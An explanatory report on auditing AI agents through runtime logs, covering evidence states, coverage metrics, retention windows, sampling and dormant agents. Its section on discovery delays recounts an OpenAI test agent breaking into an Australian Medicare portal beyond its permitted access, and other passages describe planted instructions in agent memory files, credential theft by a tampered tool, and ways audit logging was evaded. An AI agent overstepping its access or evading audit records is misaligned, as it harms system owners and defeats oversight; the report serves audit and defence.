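# Runtime logs as evidence about AI agents: observation windows, dormant agents and shared identities

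## What a runtime log records and what an auditor asks of it

An AI agent is software in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions and tools carry them out. The model reads an instruction and returns either text or a request to use a tool, such as a database query. Ordinary software around the model executes the request and passes the result back, and the model chooses the next action. A run is one execution of an agent, from its trigger to its end.

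A runtime log is the record that an agent's own software, and the systems it interacts with, make while the agent runs. Auditors check afterwards whether agents kept to the organisation's rules. They rely heavily on logs because agents often work unattended, leaving no employee who can describe what happened. The need to check on agents is growing faster than companies' means of doing so. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites a Deloitte survey in which 74% of companies expected to use agents at least moderately within two years, while 21% reported a mature way of governing them.

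### One run and the four parties that log it

The numerical examples in this report all use one invented company with 40 agents. Twenty run daily, twelve run about once every 30 days, and eight run about once a year. The company deletes its logs after 90 days. Ten of the agents share a service account (an account for software rather than a person) named svc-finance. Until the section on shared identities, we assume that the log still identifies the agent behind each action.

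One of the ten agents maintains supplier data. A supplier emails to say it has changed banks, and the email triggers a run. The agent's software sends the model the email and the agent's standing instructions, and the model returns a request to look up the supplier. The software runs the lookup and sends back the result. The model then requests an approval, which company rules require, and an employee grants it in a chat application. Next, the model requests a change to the account number. The software obtains an access token for svc-finance from the identity system (the service that checks accounts and issues credentials) and submits the change to the accounting system. The model writes a closing message and the run ends.

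Four parties log the change itself. In this illustration, their records might look like this:

| Party | Its record of the change | What the record lacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's software | 09:14:08, agent "supplier-data", version 2.3, conversation 5512, tool call "update bank account", supplier 20417, result "success" | Independent confirmation that the change took effect |
| The model provider | 09:14:05, completion c-88120, model name, the company's access key, 2,140 tokens in, 96 tokens out | Whether anyone carried out the tool call |
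| The identity system | 09:14:06, access token for the accounting system, account svc-finance | What the holder did with the token |
| The accounting system | 09:14:07, user svc-finance, supplier 20417, old account ending 3301, new account ending 7718 | The agent, the run and the reason |

The first row follows a published format, the *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring data. (A span is the record of one operation, with a start, an end and usually a link to the operation that caused it.) The document lists the fields that software can log when it starts an agent. Only the type of operation and the name of the model provider are always required. The agent's name, ID and version are required only when they are available or applicable. The instructions, incoming messages and model output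 are opt-in, with a warning that messages probably contain personal data, so a company that keeps the defaults logs no text that could show why the agent acted. The list also doesn't include the account the agent used or the person who authorised the run, though a company can add both.

A companion document, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, defines a record for each call to the model. One recommended field is the ID of the model's response, which would let an auditor match the first row of the table with the second.

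The example's accounting system borrows from SAP, a large vendor of business software. According to SAP's *Vendors*, when a user changes a field in a supplier's record, the system records the time, the user name and the field's previous contents. SAP's *Change History* describes a similar view that shows old and new values side by side, including bank details.

No single party holds everything, and Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) give the basic reason in *Visibility into AI Agents*. Whoever operates an agent can generally see all of its outputs, while the provider of a tool sees only what reaches that tool. A party also may not store what it can see. Chan and colleagues note that some model providers sell access without logging inputs or outputs, in which case the record in the second row of the table may not exist.

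Wang and colleagues compare sixteen methods of logging AI agents and find that most run inside the agent's software, where they record each step in detail. A smaller group intercepts traffic at a tool or gateway, which captures actions the agent's software never logged but gives less information about which agent took them. Only a few methods combine the two approaches. The methods record permissions and the links between cooperating agents less consistently than inputs, outputs and timings, yet auditors need those facts to determine whether an agent was allowed to act and on whose behalf.

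The approval took place in a fifth system and does not appear in any of the four records. An auditor would have to know about that system before searching it.

### From event to finding

It is easy to slide from "the log has a line about a bank change" to "the agent broke the rule on bank changes". Brömme (2026), in *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes*, separates the steps in between, and the bank change can illustrate each of them:

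- An event is what happened in the world. The supplier's account number changed at 09:14:07.
- A record is a technical capture of the event, here the line in the accounting system.
- An observation puts one or more records into a standard, checked form with the type of event, the actor, the object, the time, the source, the version of the policy in force and a reference to the evidence.
- An evidence claim states a limited property of those records or observations. For example: "The accounting log contains one change to supplier 20417 on this date, and the agent's log contains a matching tool call."
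- A finding compares such claims with a rule. For example: "The rule requires an approval before the change, and the records searched contain none."

Each step can go wrong separately, as SAP's support notes show. A record can exist without the event it seems to describe. *App "Display Changes to Vendors" display logs for an IBAN change* describes a change log that contains a new IBAN (an international bank account number) for a supplier nobody had edited. Someone had changed the same bank details under another supplier or customer, and the software displays the change wherever those details are in use. An event can also leave a record that lacks the most useful fields. Another SAP note describes changes to a supplier's bank account number for which the change log holds neither the old value nor the new one.

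Sometimes an auditor has an incomplete view of a sound record. SAP's *FK08 Does Not Display All the Changes to Sensitive Fields* describes a review screen that omits changes to the account holder's name, a field that anyone looking for payment fraud would want to see. Timestamps can also mislead. SAP's *FK09 doesn't display All changes to Sensitive Fields UPDAT / UPTIM / CONFS* reports that, where a second person must confirm bank changes, the timestamp still shows the time of the original change if another is made before confirmation.

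These cases come from ordinary properties of business software, with no AI agent or attacker involved. They affect any audit that treats each log line as an event.

Brömme also sorts expected events, such as the approval, into four states. The approval is Observed if a valid matching record exists. It is Unobserved if no match exists although every required source was working and in scope. It is Violated if the evidence establishes a contrary condition, such as an approval that came after the change when the rule requires it beforehand. It is Unknown if the auditor cannot establish that the sources were working or cannot resolve whether a record matches. In the example, an auditor who has not obtained the chat application's log can only report the approval as Unknown. Brömme stresses that even an Unobserved result does not prove that the approval never took place.

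Having several sources helps, but they can disagree. Brömme describes a case in which an agent reports that a tool call failed, a gateway logs that it sent the call successfully, and the external system logs that the call arrived. If the applicable rules accept the gateway and external system logs as sufficient evidence, the call counts as Observed and the agent's contrary report becomes a separate finding of conflict. Without such a rule, the state normally stays Unknown. Counting records does not resolve the conflict, because several can depend on the same infrastructure and fail together. In the example company, the agent's software and the accounting system are the better pair to compare, provided different people administer them.

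All of this is a conceptual design from a single-author working draft, with no implementation or test. The distinctions are useful for wording an audit report carefully, but it is not yet known whether they would improve detection in practice.

### Five questions and three measures

What should a good log allow an auditor to conclude? Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, answer with five questions, each of which fills one place in the audit's verdict:

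- What happened? The log must contain the action and enough detail to reconstruct it.
- In what context? Retries, approvals and handoffs matter. If a check blocked the agent's first attempt at the bank change and the agent tried again in another form, a log of the successful attempt alone would look clean.
- Did it comply with policy?
- Who was responsible? The answer is often a delegation chain, from the person who gave authority, through one or more agents, to the action.
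- Can the auditor trust the record?

Nian and colleagues use a four-level scale for the last question. At the lowest level, anyone with access can alter entries unnoticed. At the second, nobody can delete or reorder entries. The third uses hash chaining, which links each entry to the one before by a digest, so altering an entry breaks the links after it. The fourth uses digital signatures, which an outsider can verify without relying on the original system. Signing an old log today does not raise its existing entries to the fourth level, since someone may have edited them before the log was signed.

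Three of their measures recur below. All start from the policy-relevant actions, which are the actions in a run that a rule might apply to.

- Action coverage = relevant actions with at least one field in the log ÷ all relevant actions that took place.
- Record fidelity = the average, over the actions that are in the log, of (fields present ÷ fields needed to reconstruct the action).
- Attribution completeness = relevant actions whose whole delegation chain is recoverable ÷ all relevant actions that took place.

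As an illustration, suppose the bank-change run had a poorer log than the one in the table. The run has five relevant actions: the lookup, the request for approval, the approval, the use of the token and the change. The log misses the approval, so action coverage is 4/5, or 0.8. If each action needs five fields, three of the four logged actions have all five, and the change, which lacks its old and new values, has three of the five. Record fidelity is then (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.6)/4 = 0.9. For the use of the token and the change, the log identifies the agent but not the employee on whose authority it acted. Only the lookup and the request have complete chains, so attribution completeness is 2/5, or 0.4.

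The three numbers can vary independently. A log that records only "tool called" for every action has perfect coverage and almost no fidelity. The 0.9 above is also misleadingly high, because the average leaves out the missing approval.

Coverage and attribution completeness are hard to measure in practice because both divide by the number of relevant actions that took place, which an auditor can't learn from the log alone. The auditor can get that number by running a test with planted actions or by using a second system that counts independently. For example, if the accounting system lists every bank change, the agent's log should contain a tool call for each. Without such a source, the auditor has to guess the number. Nian and colleagues set coverage to 1 by convention when no relevant action took place, so an empty log scores 1 if the agent did nothing and 0 if it did something the log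 missed. The auditor can't tell these cases apart by looking at the log.

The evidence behind the framework is thinner than its definitions. Nian and colleagues have not run an audit that measures all five dimensions on one deployed system, they give no guidance on what score is good enough, and their supporting experiments use tools they built themselves. One result is still informative. Their program Aegis intercepts each tool call before it executes and stores the tool's name, arguments, output, time and policy decision in signed records, at a median cost of 8.3 milliseconds per call. Good records of actions are evidently affordable. But even Aegis captured only the immediate executor and the session, and not the full chain behind them. (Some attribution is recoverable from surviving text when logs are missing, by methods that a later section covers.)

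### Rules that a record cannot decide

Nian and colleagues use three outcomes for an audit of a rule: comply, violate, and "undecidable from the record", which covers cases where the log omits something the rule depends on.

Suppose the example company requires someone other than the requester to approve each change to a supplier's bank details. To check this, an auditor needs at least the requester's identity, the approver's identity, the supplier and the order of events. If the log records that a change was approved but not who approved it, the auditor cannot tell whether any change followed the rule. The auditor also cannot check a rule that approvers must belong to the finance department, or a rule that nobody may approve more than ten changes a day. Logging more events would not help, because every new entry would also lack the approver's identity.

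Nian and colleagues state this as a proposition. If a rule requires a field that is absent from every step that could bear on the rule, the verdict is undecidable. This follows directly from their definition, which calls a rule decidable only when the log supplies all its required fields. They concede that the result is not deep, but it matters in practice because whoever designs the log format decides, perhaps years before any audit, which rules anyone can check.

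The definition is stricter than necessary because it requires every field a rule uses, even when one field is enough to show a violation. For example, a rule may require a payment to be below 10,000 euros and have a manager's approval. A log that shows a payment of 50,000 euros establishes a violation even if it doesn't name an approver, but under the proposition, the result is "undecidable" because a required field is missing. An auditor can mostly avoid this by splitting compound rules into single conditions. The framework also covers only rules that a machine can check against fields, which excludes rules such as "Do not disclose anything that could identify the customer".

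An undecidable verdict resembles Brömme's Unknown, but the remedies differ. Late records may resolve an Unknown caused by a delayed log, but if a verdict is undecidable because no system captured a field, the company can only change the format for future runs.

### Four reasons for a missing record

An auditor might search the example company's logs for changes to supplier 20417 and find nothing. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of context does not by itself distinguish a phase that did not occur from one that occurred but was not recorded. They suggest that software might have to log explicit markers when it enters and leaves each phase, but they leave the problem open. For an auditor, there are four possibilities.

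Perhaps no agent touched the supplier. An agent may also have made the change without any system capturing it, because logging was off or the action went through a tool that nobody had connected to the log. A system may have captured the change, but the company no longer has the record because it deletes everything after 90 days. Or the record may exist under another name. A search for the agent "supplier-data" will not find an accounting entry whose user is svc-finance, and a search by supplier can miss the change if it is on file under a different supplier with the same bank details.

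## Observation windows: which period and which events the record covers

An observation window is the period for which the auditor has usable records of a given kind of event. The example company deletes its logs after 90 days, but the window is often shorter than that, and it differs between kinds of event. The company could easily have a window of three months for bank changes and one month for the text the model wrote before making them.

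### What determines a window

Five things determine where a window begins and ends, and how densely records fill it:

- When collection began. A log holds nothing from before the company switched it on.
- How often the system takes a sample. Some tools log every event, while others take a snapshot at intervals. If a tool lists the running agents once an hour, a five-minute run that starts at a random moment has a 1 in 12 chance of appearing on the list.
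- How late records arrive. Minutes or hours can pass between an event and the moment when a search can find its record.
- When the system deletes records. The time it keeps them is the retention period.
- Which dates the investigator may examine. A contract or mandate can set limits, as in the Hugging Face intrusion that a later section describes.

Suppose a log records every event and an auditor searches it at time T. Let S be the time when collection began, R the retention period, L the longest time a record takes to arrive, and A and B the first and last dates the auditor may examine. The observation window runs from the latest of S, T − R and A to the earlier of T − L and B.

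The example company's auditor searches the log of the agents' software at 9 a.m. on 1 October. The auditor is allowed to examine the third quarter, from 1 July to 30 September. The company has deleted everything from before 3 July. It began collecting this log only on 1 August, and records take up to 24 hours to arrive. The window therefore runs from 1 August to 9 a.m. on 30 September, a little over 60 of the quarter's 92 days.

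If the auditor searches again two days later, the results will also cover the end of September without losing any earlier records, because the window still begins when collection started. But from 30 October onwards, the company deletes one day's worth of August's records each day.

The rule assumes that logging ran without interruption. If logging failed for four days in September, the auditor has to subtract those days too, but may not be able to tell from the log that it failed.

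### Agents older than the window and events too recent for it

Suppose the agent "supplier-data" was created on 10 March, and an employee gave it permission to change bank details the same day. The company deleted the records of both events in June. The August and September logs show the agent at work, but not who created it, who approved its permission or what its instructions were on 10 March.

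An auditor could make two mistakes here. One is to date the agent from its first log entry on 1 August, which is when the log began. The other is to report that nobody approved the permission. In Brömme's terms the approval is Unknown, because the records that could settle the matter no longer exist. A saved copy of the agent's current settings would help with part of this. It would show which permissions the agent has today, though not how it got them. (An agent that also didn't run during the window leaves no trace in the log at all, which is the next section's subject.)

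The same difficulty affects monitoring tools that a company installs while its agents are already running. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the system calls that agents' tools made. A system call is a program's request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to do something such as open a file or send data over a network. A log of system calls can therefore contain actions that the agent's own software never logged.

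King and colleagues ran each session in a fresh container, an isolated environment with its own set of processes, and attached a sensor to the container's first process. The sensor followed every process that descended from the first one. No outside process could become a descendant, so every record in the log belonged to that session. They checked this by running three sessions at once, each with a distinct tag, and repeating the test for a total of ten runs. None of the 8,240 recorded events carried a tag from another session.

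The guarantee depends on the sensor running before the agent starts. King and colleagues leave long-running agents that predate the sensor to future work, so their results don't establish how well the method works for such agents. One likely difficulty is that a program can open a network connection once and use it for days. If the sensor starts after the connection opens, its log may show data going out but not the earlier call that gave the destination. A company can avoid this by restarting each agent after installing the sensor, and the observation window for that agent then begins at the restart.

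The cause of an agent's behavior can also predate the window even when the whole run falls inside it. In some of the attacks that King and colleagues staged, someone plants an instruction in a file of notes that an agent keeps between sessions, and the agent follows it when it reads the file in a new session. If the instruction was planted before the window opened, the auditor has a complete record of the harmful run but can't tell from it who planted the instruction.

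A search run too soon can miss events at the recent end of the window because their records haven't arrived yet. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes a test in which the researchers performed several actions on an agent and then searched Microsoft's audit log. After 30 minutes they found only two kinds of record. The rest could still have been delayed, so the researchers waited 24 hours, the normal limit for late arrivals in that log, before concluding that those records were missing.

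Late arrival can also produce false findings when an auditor compares two logs. If the example company's accounting system makes its records searchable at once and the agents' software takes a day, a comparison on the same afternoon will turn up bank changes with no matching tool call, which look like changes made outside the agents' software. The auditor should leave them as Unknown until the slower log has caught up. If nobody knows a log's delay, the auditor can perform a harmless action and time how long its record takes to appear.

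### How long a discovery can wait

Most investigations begin some time after the agent's action, when a customer complains or a review finds a problem. An investigator can reconstruct the action from a log only if this delay is no longer than the log's retention period and the log recorded the action in enough detail.

D ends when someone copies the relevant records or suspends their deletion, not when an organisation first hears about the incident. It therefore includes the time that a warning sits unread in an inbox and the time that staff take to decide that it is genuine. D also differs between organisations, because the company that runs an agent and the owner of the system it enters usually hold separate logs and learn of the incident at different times.

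An OpenAI agent's access to an Australian government website in June 2026 shows how these delays add up. OpenAI was testing an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Services Australia, which runs Medicare, learned of this from an OpenAI email in September.

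The table follows Information Age's account, which draws on emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The last two columns are calculations, and the 90-day log is hypothetical.

| Date in 2026, Australian Eastern time | What happened | Days since the access | Days left on a 90-day log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June, about 4–5 a.m. | The agent enters the portal | 0 | 90 |
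| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident internally | 54 | 36 |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 | 7 |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Services Australia's security team finds the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 | 6 |
| 14 September | The team starts checking whether the vulnerability is real | 87 | 3 |
| 15 September | The team confirms the vulnerability | 88 | 2 |
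| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security bodies have heard | 92 | None |

Press reports usually give the delay before notification as 84 days. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026), for instance, counts from 18 June to 10 September. The gap is 83 days on either the American or the Australian calendar, so the published count seems to combine the US date of the access with the Australian date of the email. When OpenAI sent its email, a log kept for 90 days would have had six days left by the published count and seven by a consistent one. One day rarely matters, but it can near the end of a window, so auditors would do well to convert all times to one time zone before comparing them with a deletion date.

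A 30-day log would have expired on 19 July, more than three weeks before OpenAI's team documented the incident, so even an immediate response in September would have been too late. With a 90-day log, the records would have survived only if the security team had preserved them while it was still checking the report. If it had waited for instructions from the national bodies, it would have been about two days late.

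The figures show what two common retention periods would have allowed. The accounts cited here don't give the portal's actual retention period, so none of this shows that anyone lost a log.

More is public about OpenAI's own records. OpenAI found the June run during a retrospective review of billions of evaluation and training runs, so at least some records of that run survived for 54 days. Those records were fairly detailed. OpenAI told Services Australia by email that the agent had made the server carry out instructions without an account or password, read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI also offered to supply supporting evidence.

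OpenAI also appears to hold much older records. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company was reviewing its agents' testing back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Such a review requires records from about eleven months earlier, though every run may not have left a complete one.

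Records kept for that long also take a long time to search. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI was using AI models and about 7,000 dedicated processors to search around 50 petabytes (50,000 terabytes) of data, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day. A company can satisfy D ≤ R for its own logs and still take so long to find an incident that D exceeds R for another organisation's logs.

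On the government side, the public statements mostly concern detection. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports. Kwon agreed at the inquiry that, without OpenAI's email, the breach might have gone undiscovered. Neither statement establishes whether the portal's logs contained the agent's requests, because a system can log an intrusion without anyone reading the log or any alarm going off.

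Services Australia's check on 15 September established that the vulnerability existed, but showing that an agent had used it in June requires a record from June, held by either side. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* describes a forensic investigation, assisted by Australia's signals intelligence agency, into questions such as which other government systems the incident affected. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a machine-assisted digest of other outlets' reports, the government later accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review but had not yet released the full report. One recommendation was a time limit for reporting breaches caused by AI systems. Such a limit shortens D for the affected system's owner, who doesn't know to start preserving logs until they learn of the breach.

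### What common products keep by default

Retention periods of 30 and 90 days are realistic. The table below lists default retention periods from the 2025 documentation of OpenAI, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft, GitHub and Anthropic. Vendors revise these defaults and customers can often change them, so an auditor should use the table to decide what to ask about and check the settings in force at the time of the events.

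| Product | Record | Default retention (2025) | Qualification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI API | Responses stored for the customer | 30 days | The customer can turn storage off |
| OpenAI API | Logs for detecting abuse | Up to 30 days | OpenAI keeps these for its own use |
| AWS CloudTrail | Event history of an AWS account | 90 days | Covers management events only |
| Microsoft Entra | Sign-ins and changes to accounts | 7 days free, 30 days with a paid premium licence | Customers can export the logs and keep them longer |
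| Microsoft Purview | Audit log of Microsoft 365 | 180 days | One year for some records under a premium licence |
| GitHub | An organisation's audit log | 180 days | 7 days for Git events, such as copying or uploading code |
| Claude Code | Session transcripts on the user's computer | 30 days | The user can change the period |

An investigator who checked these records 83 days after an action would find that the stored model responses, the Entra sign-ins, the Git events and the coding agent's transcripts had all expired under the default settings. CloudTrail's history would keep its record of the action for another week, and the Purview log and the rest of GitHub's audit log would keep theirs for about three more months.

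Most of the records that could explain an agent's behaviour expire early. A transcript or stored response contains the text the model received and produced, while an audit log contains the resulting action and the account used. An investigator who arrives late may therefore be able to establish that an agent changed a setting, but not whether a user asked for the change, a malicious document prompted it or the model misunderstood its task.

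An auditor usually needs several logs to reconstruct a whole run, and can do so only for the period they all cover. Suppose the auditor of the example company searches on 1 October. The accounting system's records go back to 3 July, the agent software's log to 1 August, and the model provider's stored responses to 1 September. The auditor can follow a September bank change from the model's text to the accounting entry. For August the model's text is missing, and for July only the accounting entry is left. If a report gave the audit period as "July to September", that would be accurate only for the accounting records.

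Lengthening the retention period helps only with records that still exist. Microsoft doubled Purview's standard period from 90 to 180 days in October 2023, but only for records made from then on. An auditor who finds a long period in today's settings should therefore ask when the company adopted it. The law also requires some companies to keep certain records for a set period, which a later section covers.

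### Missing events within a covered period

A log can omit whole classes of event even while it is running and within its retention period. CloudTrail's event history, for example, covers management events, such as the creation of a server, but leaves out data events, such as reading a file in storage. Customers have to set up separate logging to record those. An agent that copied a thousand customer files last week might therefore not appear in the event history.

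Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software, found such an omission in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Microsoft's documentation stated that Copilot Studio logged administrative actions on agents by default. In the test described above, Datadog's researchers created an agent, changed its authentication settings (which control whether users must sign in), changed the settings of App Insights (a service that can log the agent's conversations), shared the agent with other users and published it. The only records they found were of the agent's creation and of a general type of event for calls to the platform, with none for the other four actions.

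Datadog reported this to Microsoft on 2 September 2025. Microsoft reproduced the problem, rated it "important" and fixed it by early October, but later tests went less well.

| Action | Late August and September 2025 | Mid-October 2025 | Later retests, from November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change authentication | Not logged | Logged | Logged occasionally or not at all |
| Change App Insights settings | Not logged | Logged | Logged occasionally or not at all |
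| Share the agent | Not logged | Logged | No gap reported |
| Publish the agent | Not logged | Logged | No gap reported |

Microsoft worked on a further fix over the winter, and in March 2026 its engineers told Datadog that they couldn't reproduce the remaining fault. Datadog's own tests still showed it when the post appeared on 10 March. The fault may depend on something particular to a customer's environment, in which case neither company's test would reliably predict what another organisation will find. An organisation that relies on these records should perform the four actions on its own test agent and check the records a day later.

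Datadog noticed the missing records on 29 August 2025 and also can't say when the gap began. An audit covering the summer of 2025 could reasonably treat the log as unverified for these four actions throughout that period.

Datadog describes how someone with permission to edit an agent could have removed the sign-in requirement, switched off App Insights and published the result. None of these three changes would have left an audit record. That person could then have questioned the agent anonymously from outside the company and extracted whatever internal data it had access to. The conversations would also have gone unrecorded, because App Insights would have been off and Microsoft's separate record of Copilot interactions requires a signed-in user. An unlogged change to a log's settings can therefore end an observation window without the auditor knowing. Fixing the audit log in October wouldn't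 have reversed such a change. An agent opened to anonymous users in September would have stayed open, with nothing in the later log to explain why, so the auditor also needs to inspect the agents' current settings.

For indirect evidence about the affected period, Datadog suggests searching for sign-ins to Copilot Studio and for the event types that did work, which would at least show who had been using the tool. It also offers searches for changes to authentication and App Insights. These searches rely on the two event types that Datadog's retests found to be unreliable, so any results are useful, but a lack of results is only weak evidence that no changes were made.

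Zack Korman, of the security company Pistachio, described another gap in *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* (2025). It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads and summarises a company's documents. Normally, when Copilot summarises a file for a user, the audit log contains an entry that names the file. Korman found that if the user asked Copilot not to link to the file in its answer, Copilot still provided the summary, but the entry no longer showed that it had accessed the file. Microsoft fixed the fault in August 2025 after he reported it.

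This gives an auditor a different problem from the Copilot Studio gap, because the log still contained the interaction and a check that Copilot logging was on would have passed. Only the reference to the file was missing, and an ordinary user could cause that with a phrase in the prompt. A company that wanted to know whether a departing employee had used Copilot to read confidential files would have searched for the file names and found nothing.

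### Events below the agent's own log

Sometimes a log misses an action through nobody's mistake, because the action happens at a level the log doesn't cover. King and colleagues give the example of a third-party tool that an attacker has altered. A user asks the agent for legitimate work, the agent calls the tool, and the tool returns a correct result. Meanwhile, the tool's code reads a file of credentials, writes them to a hidden file and sends them to the attacker. The theft appears in the system calls, but the agent's log shows only an ordinary, successful tool call.

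To measure how much this matters, King and colleagues recorded 4,047 sessions covering 17 types of threat. They then trained or prompted ten detectors to tell harmful sessions from harmless ones. Each detector used only the agent-level evidence, only the system calls, or both. Using both generally gave the best results. Detectors with only one kind of evidence did poorly on some attacks that detectors with only the other kind identified well, so a company that records only one kind will miss some attacks however long it keeps its logs.

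This is limited evidence, because King and colleagues wrote the attacks themselves and most of the sessions used one small model. System calls are also hard to interpret. A session produced around 3,500 events on average, and the typical harmful session resembled the typical harmless one on the measurements that mattered most for detection. The two kinds of session differed in their extreme values. An auditor could find the theft in a log at this level, but would still need to know roughly what to search for.

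### Levels of detail and sampling

Companies also choose to leave things out, mostly to save storage or to keep confidential data out of their logs. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software in containers across many machines, makes the choice explicit. Its administrators write an audit policy, a list of rules that assigns each type of request one of four levels. Suppose an agent asks Kubernetes to replace the software that a payment service runs:

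| Audit level | What the log would contain |
| --- | --- |
| None | Nothing |
| Metadata | The account, the time, the type of request and the name of the payment service |
| Request | The same, plus the content of the request, including which software the agent wanted to install |
| RequestResponse | The same, plus the reply from Kubernetes |

At the Metadata level, the log shows an auditor that the agent's account changed the payment service, but not what it changed. In Nian and colleagues' terms, action coverage is complete but record fidelity is low. The RequestResponse level records more detail, but if the agent reads a stored password, the log will contain a copy of it, which more people may be able to read. The example policy in the Kubernetes documentation uses the Metadata level for stored secrets.

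Kubernetes applies the first rule in an audit policy that matches a request and ignores the rest. If an early rule assigns None to a busy account to reduce noise, a stricter rule further down has no effect on that account, and the log omits anything an agent does through it. If the administrators supply no policy, Kubernetes logs no audit events. An auditor therefore needs the policy and the dates of any changes to it before drawing conclusions from the log.

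Sampling leaves out events by chance. Monitoring software groups the spans of one run into a trace, and a busy service may produce more traces than its owner wants to pay for. Many companies therefore keep only a random fraction. OpenTelemetry's standard software keeps every trace by default, so sampling is a decision the auditor can ask about.

If the company keeps a random 10% of traces, an incident confined to one trace has a 90% chance of being missing from the log. That chance is the same whether the trace contains one suspicious tool call or fifty, because the software normally decides whether to keep a trace when it starts and applies that decision to everything in it.

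A trace of misbehavior is more likely to survive if the agent misbehaves repeatedly. If it does so in k separate runs and the software decides independently whether to keep each trace, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.9^k, which is 52% for 7 runs, 90% for 22 and 95% for 29. But of 22 harmful runs, the company would keep traces of only about two on average, which is enough to show that there was a problem but not to list every payment that went wrong.

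A 10% sample is good enough for the purpose most companies have in mind. If "supplier-data" runs 300 times in a month, about 30 traces are enough for a rough estimate of how long a run usually takes. But if an auditor uses the same sample to look for one unauthorised bank change, there is a 90% chance that the trace that could explain it is missing. The accounting system will still have the change, because it doesn't sample.

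Some companies wait until a trace is complete before deciding whether to keep it, so they can keep every trace that contains an error or took unusually long. This helps engineers more than auditors. When an agent sends a supplier's payments to a fraudster's account, the trace shows a quick task with no errors, so it is kept or discarded at random like the rest. The example company could prevent this by also keeping every trace that contains the tool call "update bank account".

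## Agents that rarely run

An agent that does not run during the observation window will not appear in the log, even if the log is complete. In the example company, one agent prepares the suppliers' tax statements and runs for an hour every January. An auditor who searches the log for July to September will find no record of it, although it still has the access it needs to run again.

This agent is dormant, meaning it is able and authorised to act but did not run during the observation window. The table compares it with four other kinds of agent that are easy to confuse with it. Each test case is a situation that an auditor could set up with a harmless agent to check whether a search method can handle it.

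| Kind | Definition | Test case | What a sound audit would report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dormant | Able and authorised to act, but without a run in the window | The tax agent ran in January and will run again next January; the auditor searches July to September | The agent exists and has no runs in the window |
| Intermittent | Active only part of the time, so a periodic check may miss it | An agent connects to its model for five seconds out of every ten while a scanner takes occasional snapshots | How many snapshots caught the agent, and when the scanner took them |
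| Ephemeral | Runs briefly and then ceases to exist | A script starts, works for five seconds and exits, all between two snapshots | A record of the script starting, or a warning that snapshots can't find such agents |
| Orphaned | Still able to act, but without a responsible owner | The employee who built a reporting agent left in May, and the agent still runs every Monday | The agent's runs, and the lack of an owner |
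| Retired | Out of service, with its access withdrawn | The company shut down a travel-booking agent in August; the auditor tries its old key | The key fails, and records of earlier runs survive |

Whether an agent counts as dormant depends on the observation window. An auditor who searches one summer's logs would call the tax agent dormant, but one who searches the whole year's logs would not. "Orphaned" describes an agent's ownership, not its activity. Obsidian Security's *AI Agent Creator Visibility* (2026) uses the word for an agent that keeps running on the credentials it received when it was built, after the company has disabled its creator's account. An orphaned agent may run every day, or it may be dormant, in which case perhaps nobody remembers that it exists.

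If a company stops an agent but leaves its program, permissions and key in place, someone could start it again, so an auditor should treat it as dormant rather than retired, whatever the company calls it. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a proposal for governing large populations of agents, uses "dormant" differently, for agents that have finished their task but whose identities and records persist. It calls for a procedure to retire these agents and keep their history for investigators. The term "sleeper agent" refers to something else, a model trained to change its behaviour when a trigger appears, which may run every day.

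### The chance of a window without a run

Suppose an agent runs at random moments, r times a day on average, and one run makes the next neither more nor less likely. Divide a window of T days into n short intervals. The chance of a run in any one interval is about rT/n, so the chance that none of them contains a run is (1 − rT/n)^n. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches

P(no run) = e^(−rT).

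An agent that runs r times a day on average should run about rT times in a window of T days. If rT is 1, the chance of seeing no runs is 37%, and if rT is 3, it is 5%. A 90-day window therefore has a 78% chance, e^(−90/365), of missing an agent that runs once a year on average. A 95% chance of seeing that agent at least once requires about three years of logs.

Many agents run on a fixed schedule instead. If the agent runs once every P days, and P is longer than the window, the chance of missing it is

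P(no run) = 1 − T/P.

A 90-day window therefore misses a yearly job about 75% of the time. The formulas for scheduled and random runs give similar results over such a short window, but very different results over a full year. A full-year window must contain a scheduled yearly run (if the schedule worked) but has a 37% chance of missing a random one.

The 75% applies when the auditor doesn't know the date of the job. A search of the logs from July to September will miss the tax agent, which runs in January, so finding an agent's schedule is better than calculating a probability.

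Neither formula works for an agent that runs only when a condition is met. Suppose one of the company's agents stops all payments to a supplier when a court declares the supplier insolvent. If no supplier has become insolvent, the log contains no runs, whether it covers three months or ten years. The auditor has no rate to put into either formula, and a longer log puts no upper limit on the chance that the agent will run next week.

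When a log shows no runs, it helps to check whether the condition that triggers the agent occurred during the observation window. For example, an agent may be set to run when a supplier becomes insolvent. If court records list two insolvent suppliers during the window and the log shows no run for either, the agent may be broken or switched off, or the log may be incomplete. If no supplier became insolvent, the auditor would have to simulate an insolvency in a test copy to learn what the agent does.

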